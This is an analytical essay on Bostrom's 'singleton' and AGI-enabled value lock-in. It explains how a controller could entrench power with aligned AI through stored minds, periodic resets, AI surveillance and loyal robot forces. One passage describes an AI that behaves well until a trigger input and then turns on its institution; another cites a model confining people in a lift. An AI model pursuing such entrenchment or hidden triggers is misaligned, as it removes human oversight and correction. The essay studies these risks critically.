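# The singleton and value lock-in as attractions to would-be controllers of AGI

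## The singleton: a world with one highest decision-maker

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, strong enough to prevent any threat to its supremacy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the term into discussions of humanity's long-term future in the early 2000s. Value lock-in, a related term, is a state in which some set of values keeps directing events for a very long time and hardly anything can change it. Both terms appear in debates about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), often in warnings that one party could end up deciding everything for everyone. That prospect could also appeal to a government or a company founder who expects to be that party.

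Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people can do. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field, though the definition in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2017) covers any such intellect, whether or not it is a machine. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers or users intend. The controller is the person, company or government that would direct an AGI and, through it, the world order. Alignment affects who can be the controller, because the makers of a superintelligence would hold its power if it reliably did what they intended, but it might hold that power itself if it did not.

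### Bostrom's definition

The term "singleton" came from a worry about evolution. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) imagined a future in which minds run on computers and can copy themselves almost instantly. Minds that spend everything on productive work would then outcompete minds that keep some time for play and other pursuits that people value. A society could protect the second kind by taxing the first, but a rival society without the tax would outgrow it. Bostrom concluded that the only remedy might be a world with one independent agency at the top, and he called this arrangement a singleton.

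Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005), published in a philosophy journal the following year, gives the full definition. In set theory, a singleton is a set with exactly one member. Bostrom's singleton is a world order with only one decision-making agency at the top. That agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

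Both are abilities, so the definition depends on what the agency could do. An agency able to stop every rival would meet the first condition even if no rival ever appeared. A popular world council would not meet it if an army could overthrow the council, however smoothly it governed.

Very different arrangements could meet the definition. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine with no rival able to threaten its existence or thwart its plans, and a human mind copied into a computer and enhanced until it dominated the world. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) also lists a stable alliance of leading powers.

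A singleton, as Bostrom uses the term, does not need a ruler. Suppose a moral code tells its followers to treat one another better than they treat outsiders. Once enough people follow it and can check who else does, outsiders lose by staying outside, so self-interest leads them to join. The code could spread this way until everyone followed it. If it also prescribed enough to coordinate behaviour across the whole world towards common goals, Bostrom would count the result as a singleton. He would also count a future in which all sufficiently advanced cultures come to hold fundamentally the same values of their own accord.

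The concept of a singleton is much broader than world government. A world government ordinarily has offices, laws and officials, whereas a singleton needs only some way of settling what the world as a whole does. According to Bostrom, all forms of singleton can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, in which every party would gain from common restraint but none can safely hold back alone. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, Pablo defines the requirement even more loosely, saying that humanity has to behave roughly like a coherent agent.

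The definition uses "agency" so broadly that it covers even a moral code, which makes it hard to say how much coordination a world could have without becoming a singleton. This breadth also matters to anyone who hopes to be in charge. A dictatorship has a controller, and a superintelligent machine may have one too, if its makers choose its goals. A world republic gives its officials only temporary control, and a moral code that everybody follows puts no one in control. Someone who treats the definition as a plan is therefore thinking of only a few of the forms it covers.

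A singleton also doesn't have to be monolithic. Bostrom compares it to a liberal democratic state, which contains an enormous variety of people and groups with their own goals, and he says the inhabitants or their representatives could set the singleton's goals. A superintelligent machine might enforce a few background conditions, such as security, and govern so lightly that people hardly noticed it from day to day. Bostrom adds in the 2004 essay that it could leave novelty and experiment alone because it could still step in later if some development turned malignant.

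This kind of variety falls short of pluralism, in which several independent powers and ways of life persist and can correct or replace one another. Groups inside a singleton may correct each other, and in a democratic one they may vote out the people in office, but no group can replace the singleton itself against its will. Alex_Altair, Zack_M_Davis and colleagues write in *Singleton*, an encyclopedia entry on the forum LessWrong, that a singleton could allow diverse forms of organisation within strict limits.

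### Three hard cases

From 1945 until the first Soviet test in 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. Experts and government officials regularly compare the possible arrival of superintelligence with that period, according to *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, an article from the Modern War Institute at the US military academy at West Point. Was the United States a singleton for those four years?

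The United States plainly lacked the second of Bostrom's powers, since it could not tax Soviet citizens or redraw Soviet borders. Whether it had the first is harder to judge, because that depends on what the country could have done. Some prominent intellectuals, among them the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann, favoured threatening or launching a nuclear attack while the monopoly lasted. Whether this would have worked is disputed. In the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post on LessWrong, JoshuaFox argued that the United States could have struck Soviet cities with its first few bombs and built more while the enemy was off balance. Lumifer replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory and army and most of its manufacturing capacity to Germany in 1941 and 1942. Lumifer added that American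 bombers would have had to get past a pretty good air force, and that Stalin might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe.

These are amateurs' counterfactuals, but Lumifer's is at least based on something that happened. The opportunity was also short. A commenter on *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, another LessWrong post, says it had ended by 1953, when the Soviet Union could have retaliated effectively, and guesses that Americans would not have accepted killing millions of people except in self-defence.

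It seems fairer to say that the United States had, for a few years, a doubtful chance of becoming a singleton. It did not yet have supremacy, because it would have had to win another world war to secure it. KatjaGrace added in the same discussion that even if the country as a whole could have dominated the world this way, any small group within it would have found that hard.

The United States also tried a gentler approach with the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have placed nuclear technology under an international agency and required the permanent members of the United Nations Security Council to give up their vetoes on nuclear matters. Stalin rejected the plan, and the permanent members kept their vetoes.

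The UN Security Council is not a singleton either. It has no power to tax the world's population or to allot territory, and it cannot take enforcement action against any of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) without that member's consent. Article 27 of the UN Charter, reproduced on the United Nations' *Voting System* page, requires nine votes for a procedural decision and, for any other decision, nine votes that include the concurring votes of the permanent members. Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Working Methods* (2024) observes that the permanent members use the veto to defend their national interests.

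The Security Council is not a singleton because it has no procedure for reaching a decision when its five permanent members disagree, and no means of holding them to one. Five powers could still form a singleton, since Bostrom includes a stable alliance of leading powers among his examples. He speculates that more advanced beings might be able to commit themselves to an alliance permanently and verifiably, perhaps with technologies that scan minds and control motivation. Such commitments could make five powers a singleton, but the Council's permanent members have made none.

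Bostrom stipulates that a government ruling the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies or alien civilisations within reach. Civilisations too far apart to affect one another at all could each be a singleton. A world government could therefore lose its status without any change on Earth, if one of its colonies became able to defy it. To stay supreme, it would have to deal with this before sending colonists out. In a note to the 2004 essay, Bostrom suggests that it could send only colonists with a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws and to pass that desire on to their descendants. It could also delay wide colonisation until it had the technology to ensure this.

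### The singleton hypothesis

Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He calls this an open question but thinks it is "more likely true than not". He does not say when it would happen.

His first reason is the historical trend towards larger political units, which would end in a single order if it continued far enough. Hunter-gatherer bands gave way to chiefdoms, then to city-states and nation states, and more recently multinational organisations and regional alliances have appeared above the states. His second reason is that technology could make a singleton easier to create, through better surveillance, reliable lie detection, mind control, faster communication and AI. One agency might also gain a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or in molecular nanotechnology, which would build things to atomic precision, and then stop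 others from catching up.

People might also come to want a singleton. The League of Nations and the United Nations each grew out of a world war, and Bostrom thinks that another catastrophe could speed up support for something stronger. Bostrom (2019) later made an argument in *The vulnerable world hypothesis* that could be used to support a singleton. He suggests that there may be a level of technology at which civilisation almost certainly suffers devastation by default, and that avoiding it would take much greater capacities for preventive policing and global governance.

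He grants that wider use of cryptography could make centralised control harder, and that people who think the disadvantages of a singleton are too great may resist it successfully.

The historical argument looks weak on its own because it extrapolates from one planet's history to a world government, which has never existed. In the 2004 essay, Bostrom cautions that past progress in evolution may owe much to luck and guarantees nothing about the future. He says that a singleton is the logical end of the trend toward political integration only if that trend continues. The argument from a decisive lead does not depend on the trend. It requires one developer to pull far enough ahead of the rest, which is a separate and more contested claim.

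The word "eventually" also matters, because the hypothesis comes true if a singleton forms once, at any time. If the chance of that is *p* in each century, whatever happened in earlier centuries, the chance that a singleton has formed after *n* centuries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at only 1 per cent, the chance is about 63 per cent after ten thousand years. Bostrom offers no such calculation, and it fails if humanity dies out first, or if *p* shrinks because independent colonies have spread beyond anyone's reach. But it shows how a person can accept the hypothesis and still think it very unlikely that any existing government or company will rule the singleton.

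### A neutral term and three readings of it

The definition leaves open whether a singleton is desirable, and Bostrom writes that singletons could be "good, bad, or neutral". He lists advantages, such as an end to arms races, and disadvantages, chiefly that if a singleton goes bad, its whole civilisation does too. Alex_Altair and colleagues note that a singleton need not support a civilisation at all and might destroy it on coming to power.

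In the main text of his 2002 paper, Bostrom described a small group that controls the first superintelligence and selects its goals. The future might then reflect only the idiosyncratic values of the superintelligence's owners or designers. He counted this as an existential catastrophe, depending on what those values were. He defined such a catastrophe as an outcome that wipes out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically curtails its potential. In the appendix he proposed the singleton as a possible protection against a different catastrophe, giving a democratic world government and a friendly superintelligence as examples. Yet the small group's regime, if it were stable, would also be a singleton by the 2005 definition. Readers therefore can't tell from the term alone which kind of regime a writer means, or who the writer expects to be in control.

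The singleton and value lock-in can be read as outcomes that nobody should bring about (the warning reading), as outcomes worth achieving under one's own direction (the goal reading), or as a reason to seek the lead oneself because a worse controller might otherwise get it (the preventive reading).

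## Value lock-in: how AGI could make a set of values last

A singleton can stop anyone else from replacing it, but its own values can still change. A world republic, for example, might outlaw war in one century and vote to dissolve itself in the next. Anyone who hopes to shape the world permanently therefore needs value lock-in as well as supremacy.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) gives the fullest account of how lock-in could happen. It defines a feature of civilisation as locked in at a certain time if the feature's long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. Global value lock-in applies this to the values of the powerful. Powerful actors might adopt many different values before lock-in, but afterwards they all hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt values from outside it.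 Permanent lock-in lasts until the civilisation ends, but the paper also counts lock-in that ends sooner, as long as it lasts for millions of years and substantially affects how good the future is.

Lock-in in this sense depends on what powerful actors will probably do, whereas Bostrom's singleton depends on what an agency could do. A dictator who is free to abandon his ideology, but never will, has locked it in. The philosopher William MacAskill treats such cases as central in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. He admits that there is no clear line between lock-in and other events with lasting effects. Lock-in doesn't have to give anyone what they wanted. In one of his examples, whether the United States or China becomes dominant after superintelligence arrives matters for the very long run, even if the winner's system of government later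 changes dramatically.

### How small the yearly risk has to be

A regime can be durable by ordinary standards and still be far from lock-in. If it has a 1 per cent chance of collapse each year, it has about a 37 per cent chance (0.99^100) of lasting a century and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would need a yearly risk of collapse of about 7 in 10 million.

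Finnveden and colleagues cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing human extinction or permanent collapse this century. If that risk stayed constant, humanity would have only a 37 per cent chance of avoiding both for a million years, even with no other problems. They expect an AI civilisation to do much better. Asteroids and volcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by throwing up dust that blocks the sun and kills plants, and machines with nuclear power or stored energy could run without sunlight or plants.

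The risk doesn't have to be this low from the start. MacAskill imagines a world government that can very probably survive for ten years, uses that time to secure the next twenty, and then uses those twenty to secure another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". He gives no figures for the risk, but some simple ones show that the later periods must be safer as well as longer. If the chance of falling stayed at 10 per cent in every period, the government would have about a 17 per cent chance of surviving seventeen periods, or more than a million years, and it would almost certainly fall eventually. If the chance started at 10 per cent and halved each period, its chance of never falling would be about 81 per cent.

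Even a regime that never fell could drift away from its founders' values, so a founder would have to keep both risks this low.

### Storing values, acting on them and defending them

Finnveden and colleagues argue in three steps that AGI would make value lock-in possible. The first step is preserving the values. Writing records too little, since nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology they never imagined. With AGI, an institution could store whole minds, which might be digital copies of human brains or AI systems that had spent a long time discussing hard cases with the founders. The stored values could be almost anything, such as reverence for a particular religion, a commitment to democratic decisions or a rule of always doing what a certain group of people would have wanted.

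Stored data decays, but copying can counteract this. In the comments on *AGI and Lock-In* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader called trammell asked how much extra storage it would take to keep data intact for a billion years. Finnveden used an error rate for ordinary computer memory that would give a single bit (a one or a zero) about a 0.4 per cent chance of surviving that long. He then supposed that the computer kept five copies of each bit and reset them all to the majority value once a day. A petabyte of data (a million gigabytes) would then have about a 99.99 per cent chance of surviving without one error. Keeping five such sets in different places would guard against accidents such as earthquakes, and would take 25 times the original storage in total.

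The calculation assumes that errors occur independently and that a civilisation keeps supplying electricity and spare parts. When trammell asked whether so much copying would put a civilisation at a disadvantage to its competitors, Finnveden replied that the copying would take few resources if it covered only a few crucial files, such as the minds of a few decision-makers.

The institution must then act on what it has stored. Human officials and soldiers have other desires, such as survival and status, but AGI could replace them in every task the institution depends on. Finnveden and colleagues accept that AI systems may change as they learn, so they propose constant checks. The institution could frequently reset its systems to a tested state and start fresh copies of the original AI to judge hard cases. It could give those copies different summaries of the evidence and let the majority decide.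 Systems that had learned little could also supervise those that had learned a lot.

Finally, the institution has to defend itself. The paper's argument here depends on a strong assumption, that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to set up the institution and given it the means to do so. The institution could then spread copies of everything it needed across the Earth and build loyal AI systems that far outnumber people. It would have to stop others from making weapons of mass destruction, building a rival of similar strength or escaping into space.

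The authors suspect this would take only limited surveillance, but they also consider the extreme case in which one AI watches each person all the time. In 2022, renting hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain, or more, cost about $10 an hour. The price of computing has historically fallen at least sixfold per decade.

They are confident in the steps about storage and defence, but less sure that AI systems would keep acting on the stored values.

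### Why past regimes did not last

No government has lasted close to a million years, which seems to be evidence against lock-in lasting that long. Finnveden and colleagues reply that AGI could remove the main causes of past instability.

Foreign powers ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years and the Aztec empire after about a century. Outsiders can also destabilise a country by living better. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier. A world government would have no outsiders, but AGI alone would not create such a government. The paper claims only that one would be feasible if a large enough part of the world wanted it.

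Leaders also die, and their successors may hold different values. AGI might speed up medicine enough to end ageing, and an AGI ruler would not age at all. It is unclear how much difference this would make. Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing, presumably because most dictators lose power in other ways first. The economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortality would stop anyone's values from changing. He points out in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) that firms, cities and nations have no natural lifespan, yet their values often change greatly.

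New technology has favoured new values too. Farming brought people together in larger groups and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. This source of change would end once civilisation had invented every major technology, a point that Bostrom calls technological maturity. It might end earlier if one coalition were so dominant that no invention could help its opponents catch up. Even then, a regime that wanted to stay in power, obey its people and leave their beliefs alone would have to give up one of these aims if a new technology led the people to want a different regime.

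The last cause is rebellion from within. A coup usually needs soldiers or police to take part, or at least to stand aside. A regime that relied on aligned AI would have no such people to fear, and its population would be much weaker than the regime and unable to overthrow it. AGI would make its most direct difference here, and this is probably what would most attract a would-be controller, who would no longer need to keep an army or a civil service content.

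### What the argument leaves open

Finnveden and colleagues argue that lasting institutions are feasible but say little about whether anyone will build them. They allow that almost nobody may want an institution that its own founders could never change, and that most people might come to similar views about what is good if they thought for long enough. They also think lock-in might happen without great effort, since values might settle by default once people stopped dying and technology stopped changing. In their view, locking in bad values could be a catastrophe, but people might want to make some basic human rights permanent.

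They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a regime could avoid most kinds of change by giving up economic growth and new technology. They also think it is more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, unless it meets aliens. Hanson expects competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, so he denies that the question is about "forever".

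In the comments on *AGI and Lock-In*, Wei_Dai objected to the focus on feasibility, arguing that if the only feasible method of lock-in lost 99 per cent of the universe's potential value, that loss would matter more than the feasibility. This seems right for any controller who wants more than to remain in power. A regime can gain stability by giving up growth, technology and philosophy, but it will achieve few of its other ambitions.

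### MacAskill's mechanisms

MacAskill describes how an AGI-enforced institution could work. Its founders write a constitution and align an AGI to understand it and aim to enforce it. They then let the AGI run the country, or build all military and police robots to obey the constitution and consult the AGI when the text is unclear. They store copies of the AGI in several places and periodically reload the original to check that the working systems have not strayed from it. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, instead of the Supreme Court, what the US Constitution means. One country could do this within its own borders, and two countries could enforce a treaty the same way if each could verify that the other's robots would obey it.

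Concentrated power would help such an institution last, because competition between countries and ideologies has driven much of past change. A dictator without rivals would also never have to listen to opposing arguments.

Immortality would let the same people stay in charge. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind to a computer in the 1950s, or training a close imitation of it, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

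Rulers might also design their subjects' preferences. Most future minds will probably be AI systems whose preferences somebody chose, and parents may one day be able to choose their children's preferences. A dictator would not need to watch subjects who were incapable of wanting to rebel. But even a free society might never improve its morals if it passed them on perfectly, because moral progress may depend on new generations seeing things afresh. Adults could even make their own beliefs permanent. A religious zealot, for instance, might alter his mind so that no evidence could shake his faith.

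Space settlement could make an early division of resources permanent. If star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever takes them first can keep them. The division could come soon after AGI, since MacAskill estimates that the sun produces enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to all the galaxies beyond it.

He expects many of these technologies to arrive close together. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI will probably compress a century of technological progress into a decade, unless countries agree to slow down.

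Only some of these mechanisms need a controller. The AGI-enforced constitution and the army of Stalins are both ways to carry out somebody's plan, but parents who design their children, or settlers who claim stars, could lock in much of the future without anyone intending it.

### Lock-in without a singleton, and the reverse

A singleton and value lock-in can each exist without the other, as these examples show.

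| | Values locked in | Values still open |
|---|---|---|
| **Singleton** | A world dictatorship whose AGI enforces a fixed constitution | A world republic that can amend any law and dissolve itself |
| **No singleton** | Rival blocs that each enforce a fixed constitution and cannot conquer one another | Today's independent states |

The world republic can dissolve itself, but it is still a singleton because nobody else can end it. A world government with a fixed expiry date would belong in the same category. Forethought's *Better Futures*, the series that includes MacAskill's essay, lists "explicitly temporary commitments" among the ways to keep humanity's options open.

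The rival blocs have no common decision-maker, but each bloc's values stay the same and none can impose its values on the others. The blocs might still form a singleton if AGI-enforced treaties covered enough of the world's affairs.

Writers disagree about whether competition between independent powers would prevent value lock-in. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), Holden Karnofsky identifies such competition as a possible source of continuing change, though he has also argued that advanced AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. He counts lock-in among the weakest points of his own argument about this century's importance. Hanson thinks competition could itself lead to lock-in if it eventually selected the values best suited to survive. He expects values to converge much faster if a central power regulates the competition.

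This makes the world republic less secure than it looks in the table. MacAskill has proposed that humanity take centuries to reflect on its values before doing anything irreversible. Hanson replies that a central power strong enough to protect this period of reflection might itself lock in a set of values.

### Where permanence could fail

Lock-in would be easy if an AGI kept its goals in a separate file that learning never touched, because the institution would only have to protect the file. Finnveden and colleagues admit that humans don't seem to work this way. Our values are spread across many habits and intuitions, and an AGI's might be too. Hanson sees good reasons to doubt that an AGI's values will be separate in this way, and adds that ordinary software also changes and decays.

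Today's language models provide some evidence, though only over short periods. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracks how models' stances shift when developers train them further towards preferred answers. In one experiment, this training cut a small model's support on climate-change questions by 0.41 and raised its opposition by 0.42, on a scale from 0 to 1. A different training method cut support by only 0.17. Deliberate training can evidently change a model's stances, but the results do not show that everyday learning would.

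Conversation alone seems to change values much less. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), language models played characters with assigned values through a series of conversations. By the stricter of two measures, the values of 1.9 per cent of characters drifted when GPT-4o played them, and 6.4 per cent when Gemma-4-E4B did. But many characters with moderate values ended up more traditional and more concerned with survival than their assigned profiles. This may be the worse problem for a would-be controller, because an AI could preserve values that nobody had chosen.

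Majority votes help only if the voters make different mistakes. Five independent judges who are each wrong 1 per cent of the time will reach a wrong majority about once in 100,000 decisions. If they are copies with the same flaw, they may all be wrong together. Wei_Dai gives the example of a civilisation that has locked in the aim of maximising pleasure. One of its AI systems finds an apparently convincing argument that a certain design would produce twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument exploits a flaw in reasoning that is widespread in the civilisation, so the civilisation adopts the design, which actually produces something else. Finnveden replies that a civilisation could guard against this by being "unreasonably conservative" and allowing no AI to do anything resembling philosophy, though he thinks this is a bad idea.

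A fixed constitution also has to cover situations its writers never foresaw. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) put GPT-4 in charge of an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure people or to let them come to harm through inaction. In the scenario, a deadly virus had put the city under lockdown, and a couple wanted to go down to the lobby. GPT-4 locked them in the lift to keep them safe. Later, under the same laws, it let them out, reasoning that holding them any longer would do more harm than good.

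Courts and legislatures limit such problems through precedent, appeals and amendments. Luxi He and colleagues tested two similar remedies on 5,000 scenarios, revising ambiguous rules and telling AI judges how to interpret them, and both made the judges more consistent. But revising a rule changes it, and the amendments and new precedents that keep old laws usable also move the law away from what its drafters meant. A regime that wanted its values to be permanent would have to forgo such revisions or accept some drift in those values.

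Even careful drafting may not solve the problem. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, asks whether anyone can specify in ordinary language how a decision-maker should act in truly new situations. He cites the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who observed that lawmakers know relatively little about future facts and have not fully decided their own aims.

Finnveden and colleagues would therefore store a mind that can interpret the values, instead of relying on a text. But a mind woken after ten thousand years would need to learn about the new world before ruling on it, and its ruling could depend on what it heard first. They suggest briefing several copies in different ways and letting the copies help choose the summaries. If the copies still disagreed, the institution could pick a safe but inferior option and avoid the subject in future. This would make the ruling less arbitrary,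 but whoever prepared the first summaries would still influence it somewhat.

All of this assumes that the enforcing AI is aligned to begin with. Finnveden and colleagues think that people could solve alignment given enough time and effort, but they do not predict that this will happen before AGI is in wide use. Even a system that passed every test might be disloyal. It could behave well until it saw something that the testers could not produce, such as the factors of an enormous number, and then turn against the institution. Finnveden and colleagues would supervise the system whenever such an input appeared. They would also look for bad intentions in its internal computations, though they are uncertain how readable those will be.

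An AI system is harder to test when it is more capable than its testers. An institution could avoid this problem by never improving its AI, but only if it could stop everyone else from building something better. A singleton might be able to do that, while a bloc with rivals would have to keep up with them and take more risks with alignment. If alignment fails altogether, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI systems to end up ruling the world.

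## What a single world order would protect and what it would destroy

Even if alignment succeeded and a singleton could keep its values for as long as it chose, it might not be desirable. Bostrom gives reasons for and against one in *What is a Singleton?*. His favourable case is for a singleton "of a good type" and rests on four problems that he thinks a world of many independent powers may be unable to solve.

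### Problems that independent powers may not solve

In an arms race, no country can safely hold back alone. Bostrom worries about future weapons as well as present ones, since some might cause extinction, and he adds that a race is expensive even if it never ends in war. A singleton could ban such weapons and ensure that nobody gained by breaking the ban.

The settlement of space could become a race too. Bostrom cites a model by Robin Hanson in which settlers who burn more resources to travel faster reach new territory first, so the race consumes much of what they are competing for. A singleton could prevent this by dividing up the territory in advance.

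Bostrom also hopes that a singleton could prevent extreme inequality. A state, a small elite or even one person might get superintelligence before anyone else, and then harm the rest of humanity or seize enormous resources. He grants that the winner might become a singleton by doing this, but says that a singleton formed beforehand could have shared the benefits more fairly. He is therefore defending one singleton as protection against another, and his argument holds only if the earlier one has better rulers or rules.

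Finally, a singleton could restrain evolution. Bostrom sees no firm reason to expect that competition will always favour the traits people value. He worries, for example, that it could favour minds that do nothing but work. A singleton could change which traits help beings multiply, and so in effect decide what kinds of beings will exist.

The Cold War supports part of this case. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom points out that the superpowers could have made everyone safer and saved more than ten trillion dollars by scrapping most of their nuclear weapons. Decades of effort brought only limited disarmament. But he also mentions in a note that governments phased out ozone-destroying chemicals under the Montreal Protocol, a treaty among independent states, so a singleton is evidently not always necessary. It would probably help most where a single cheat could gain a decisive advantage,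 as with weapons.

### When a singleton goes bad

Bostrom's main objection is that a bad singleton would have no outsiders to limit the damage. Today a state with a ruinous economic system may fall behind its competitors, or other states may invade it. Its people can emigrate, foreign science and technology can trickle in, and the example of better societies can inspire reform or revolution. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, likewise warns that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet". The investor Peter Thiel has attacked world government more recently.

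Some invented figures illustrate why these correctives matter. Suppose a government has a 1 per cent chance each year of going bad and, once bad, a 5 per cent chance each year of recovering. In the long run it will be bad about a sixth of the time. If the chance of recovery falls to 0.1 per cent because there are no outsiders, it will be bad about 91 per cent of the time. With that same low chance of recovery, even a singleton that was a tenth as likely to go bad each year would be bad half the time.

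In "The Totalitarian Threat", his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Caplan observes that misery did not bring down the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century. Stalin and Mao were secure while millions starved, and reform came later, when conditions were better. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home and fell only because he lost a war. The Soviet Union and China changed when new leaders were no longer willing to accept the harm the old policies caused, a shift Caplan attributes mainly to the example of richer societies abroad.

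A regime can try to keep its future leaders from making such comparisons by closing its borders, as North Korea and Communist Albania did. But then it cannot borrow foreign ideas, so it falls behind and may eventually become easy to conquer. A totalitarian world government would escape this dilemma because it could stagnate without anyone overtaking it. So would a few totalitarian states that divided the world between them, like the three in George Orwell's *1984*, since none would offer a better example. Pluralism is therefore a safeguard only if at least one independent power is worth copying.

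Caplan also gives a reason to doubt that a totalitarian singleton would protect people from other disasters. Its officials would be afraid to report bad news. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was planning to invade. Yet such regimes can do a great deal about a danger once they take it seriously, as Stalin did when he built nuclear weapons very quickly.

He estimates a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand years. His estimate drops to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall during that time, and rises to 25 per cent if the number falls to one.

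Caplan admits that this is guesswork, and the figures don't fit the rest of his chapter very well. A 25 per cent risk of lasting totalitarianism under a single world state and an overall risk of 5 per cent imply at most a 20 per cent chance that such a state will form. Yet he writes that world government seems likely to emerge over a few centuries. If "likely" means better than even odds, the overall risk should be above 12.5 per cent. Perhaps he has in mind a looser union in which separate countries continue to exist. His comparison between scenarios is more informative than his overall figure. He thinks lasting totalitarianism is 250 times as likely if the world unites under one state as if the number of countries does not fall.

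Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than today's division into separate countries does. Caplan replied that any world government would begin democratically and that the danger would come later, if it decayed with no free country left outside it. He thought it highly implausible that the first country to make a breakthrough in AI could keep its monopoly long enough to subjugate the world. If he is wrong, he has underestimated the risk of totalitarianism by discounting the route that a would-be controller of AGI would take.

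Caplan is not alarmed by his own figures, and writes in a 2008 Econlib post that he has never lain awake worrying that efforts to stop climate change or asteroid strikes might lead to a totalitarian state. In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours also considers such outcomes not particularly likely, but warns that totalitarians could capture the institutions that countries create to monitor dangerous technologies.

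### Preserving moral errors

A singleton could do lasting harm without becoming tyrannical if it sincerely tried to do good but preserved a mistake that nobody had noticed. MacAskill develops this worry in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), a book about our obligations to people who will live long after us. Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* reports that he counts the founding of a world government among the events that could lock in values.

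On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he asked listeners to imagine that the Nazis had won the Second World War and that people raised under their rule were now congratulating themselves on their moral progress. Since we too tend to favour the values we grew up with, he concluded that nobody should lock in today's Western values either.

This argument assumes that some of our important values are probably wrong, which is hard to deny when so many past societies accepted slavery. It also assumes that later generations would tend to correct these errors if they were free to. MacAskill relies on reason, reflection and empathy to bring about the corrections. He does not think competition will, since a society can have more children or a faster-growing economy without being morally better. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson doubts that expert deliberation has ever changed values much. If he is right,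 free societies will keep changing their values, but many of the changes may not be improvements.

The book's historical cases include several rulers who tried to stop such change by force. In ancient China, Confucians, Mohists, Legalists and others competed during the Hundred Schools of Thought period. MacAskill compares the philosophical culture of the time to molten glass that could still take many shapes, in a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022). The state of Qin, influenced by Legalism, conquered the rest of China in 221 BC and suppressed the competing schools. But its dynasty fell about fifteen years later, and Confucianism dominated for most of the next two thousand years.

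Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* mentions that Hitler, Mao, Pol Pot and Pope Innocent III also appear in the book. Innocent launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France that disappeared more than a century later. A Vietnamese invasion drove out Pol Pot after less than four years, a world war ended Hitler's regime, and Mao's successors abandoned much of his programme. These last three cases suggest that rulers have often failed to make their doctrines last by suppressing the alternatives. But those doctrines lost power through foreign armies or a change of leaders, and a singleton run by AGI might face neither.

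Crooked Timber, a blog written by academics, objects that MacAskill offers no measure of how malleable a society is and no thorough evidence that ours is unusually malleable. The objection weakens his claim that the present is a critical time, but it does less to weaken the argument from moral error, because a singleton could preserve a mistaken value in any period.

According to Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), MacAskill would prefer to remove the risk of lock-in altogether, but if it is going to happen anyway, he would rather have open-minded, exploratory values guide the future. He admits that removing the risk would itself require some lock-in, because people would have to make certain institutions and ideas permanent to stop anyone from locking in everything else. He calls this the "lock-in paradox". He suggests, among other things, an international rule to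 keep any single country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law keeps one company from dominating a market.

### Diversity with nobody outside to enforce it

Bostrom replies that a good singleton might maintain many different societies within itself. This would restore some of the ways of correcting mistakes that a single world order would otherwise remove, since people could leave a badly run region for a better one and regions could copy each other's successful experiments. Liberal democracies already protect much variety, and most do so without a foreign army to enforce their constitutions.

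But when a democracy fails today, neighbouring countries may still be able to correct it, whereas nobody could correct a singleton's central power against its will. Unless something could bind that power, it would preserve diversity only as long as it wanted to.

The founders of a single world order could divide power at its centre. Bostrom similarly suggests a surveillance system that would operate only if several independent parties gave permission. Dividing power would make abuse harder, but if one party captured the others, nobody outside could restore the balance.

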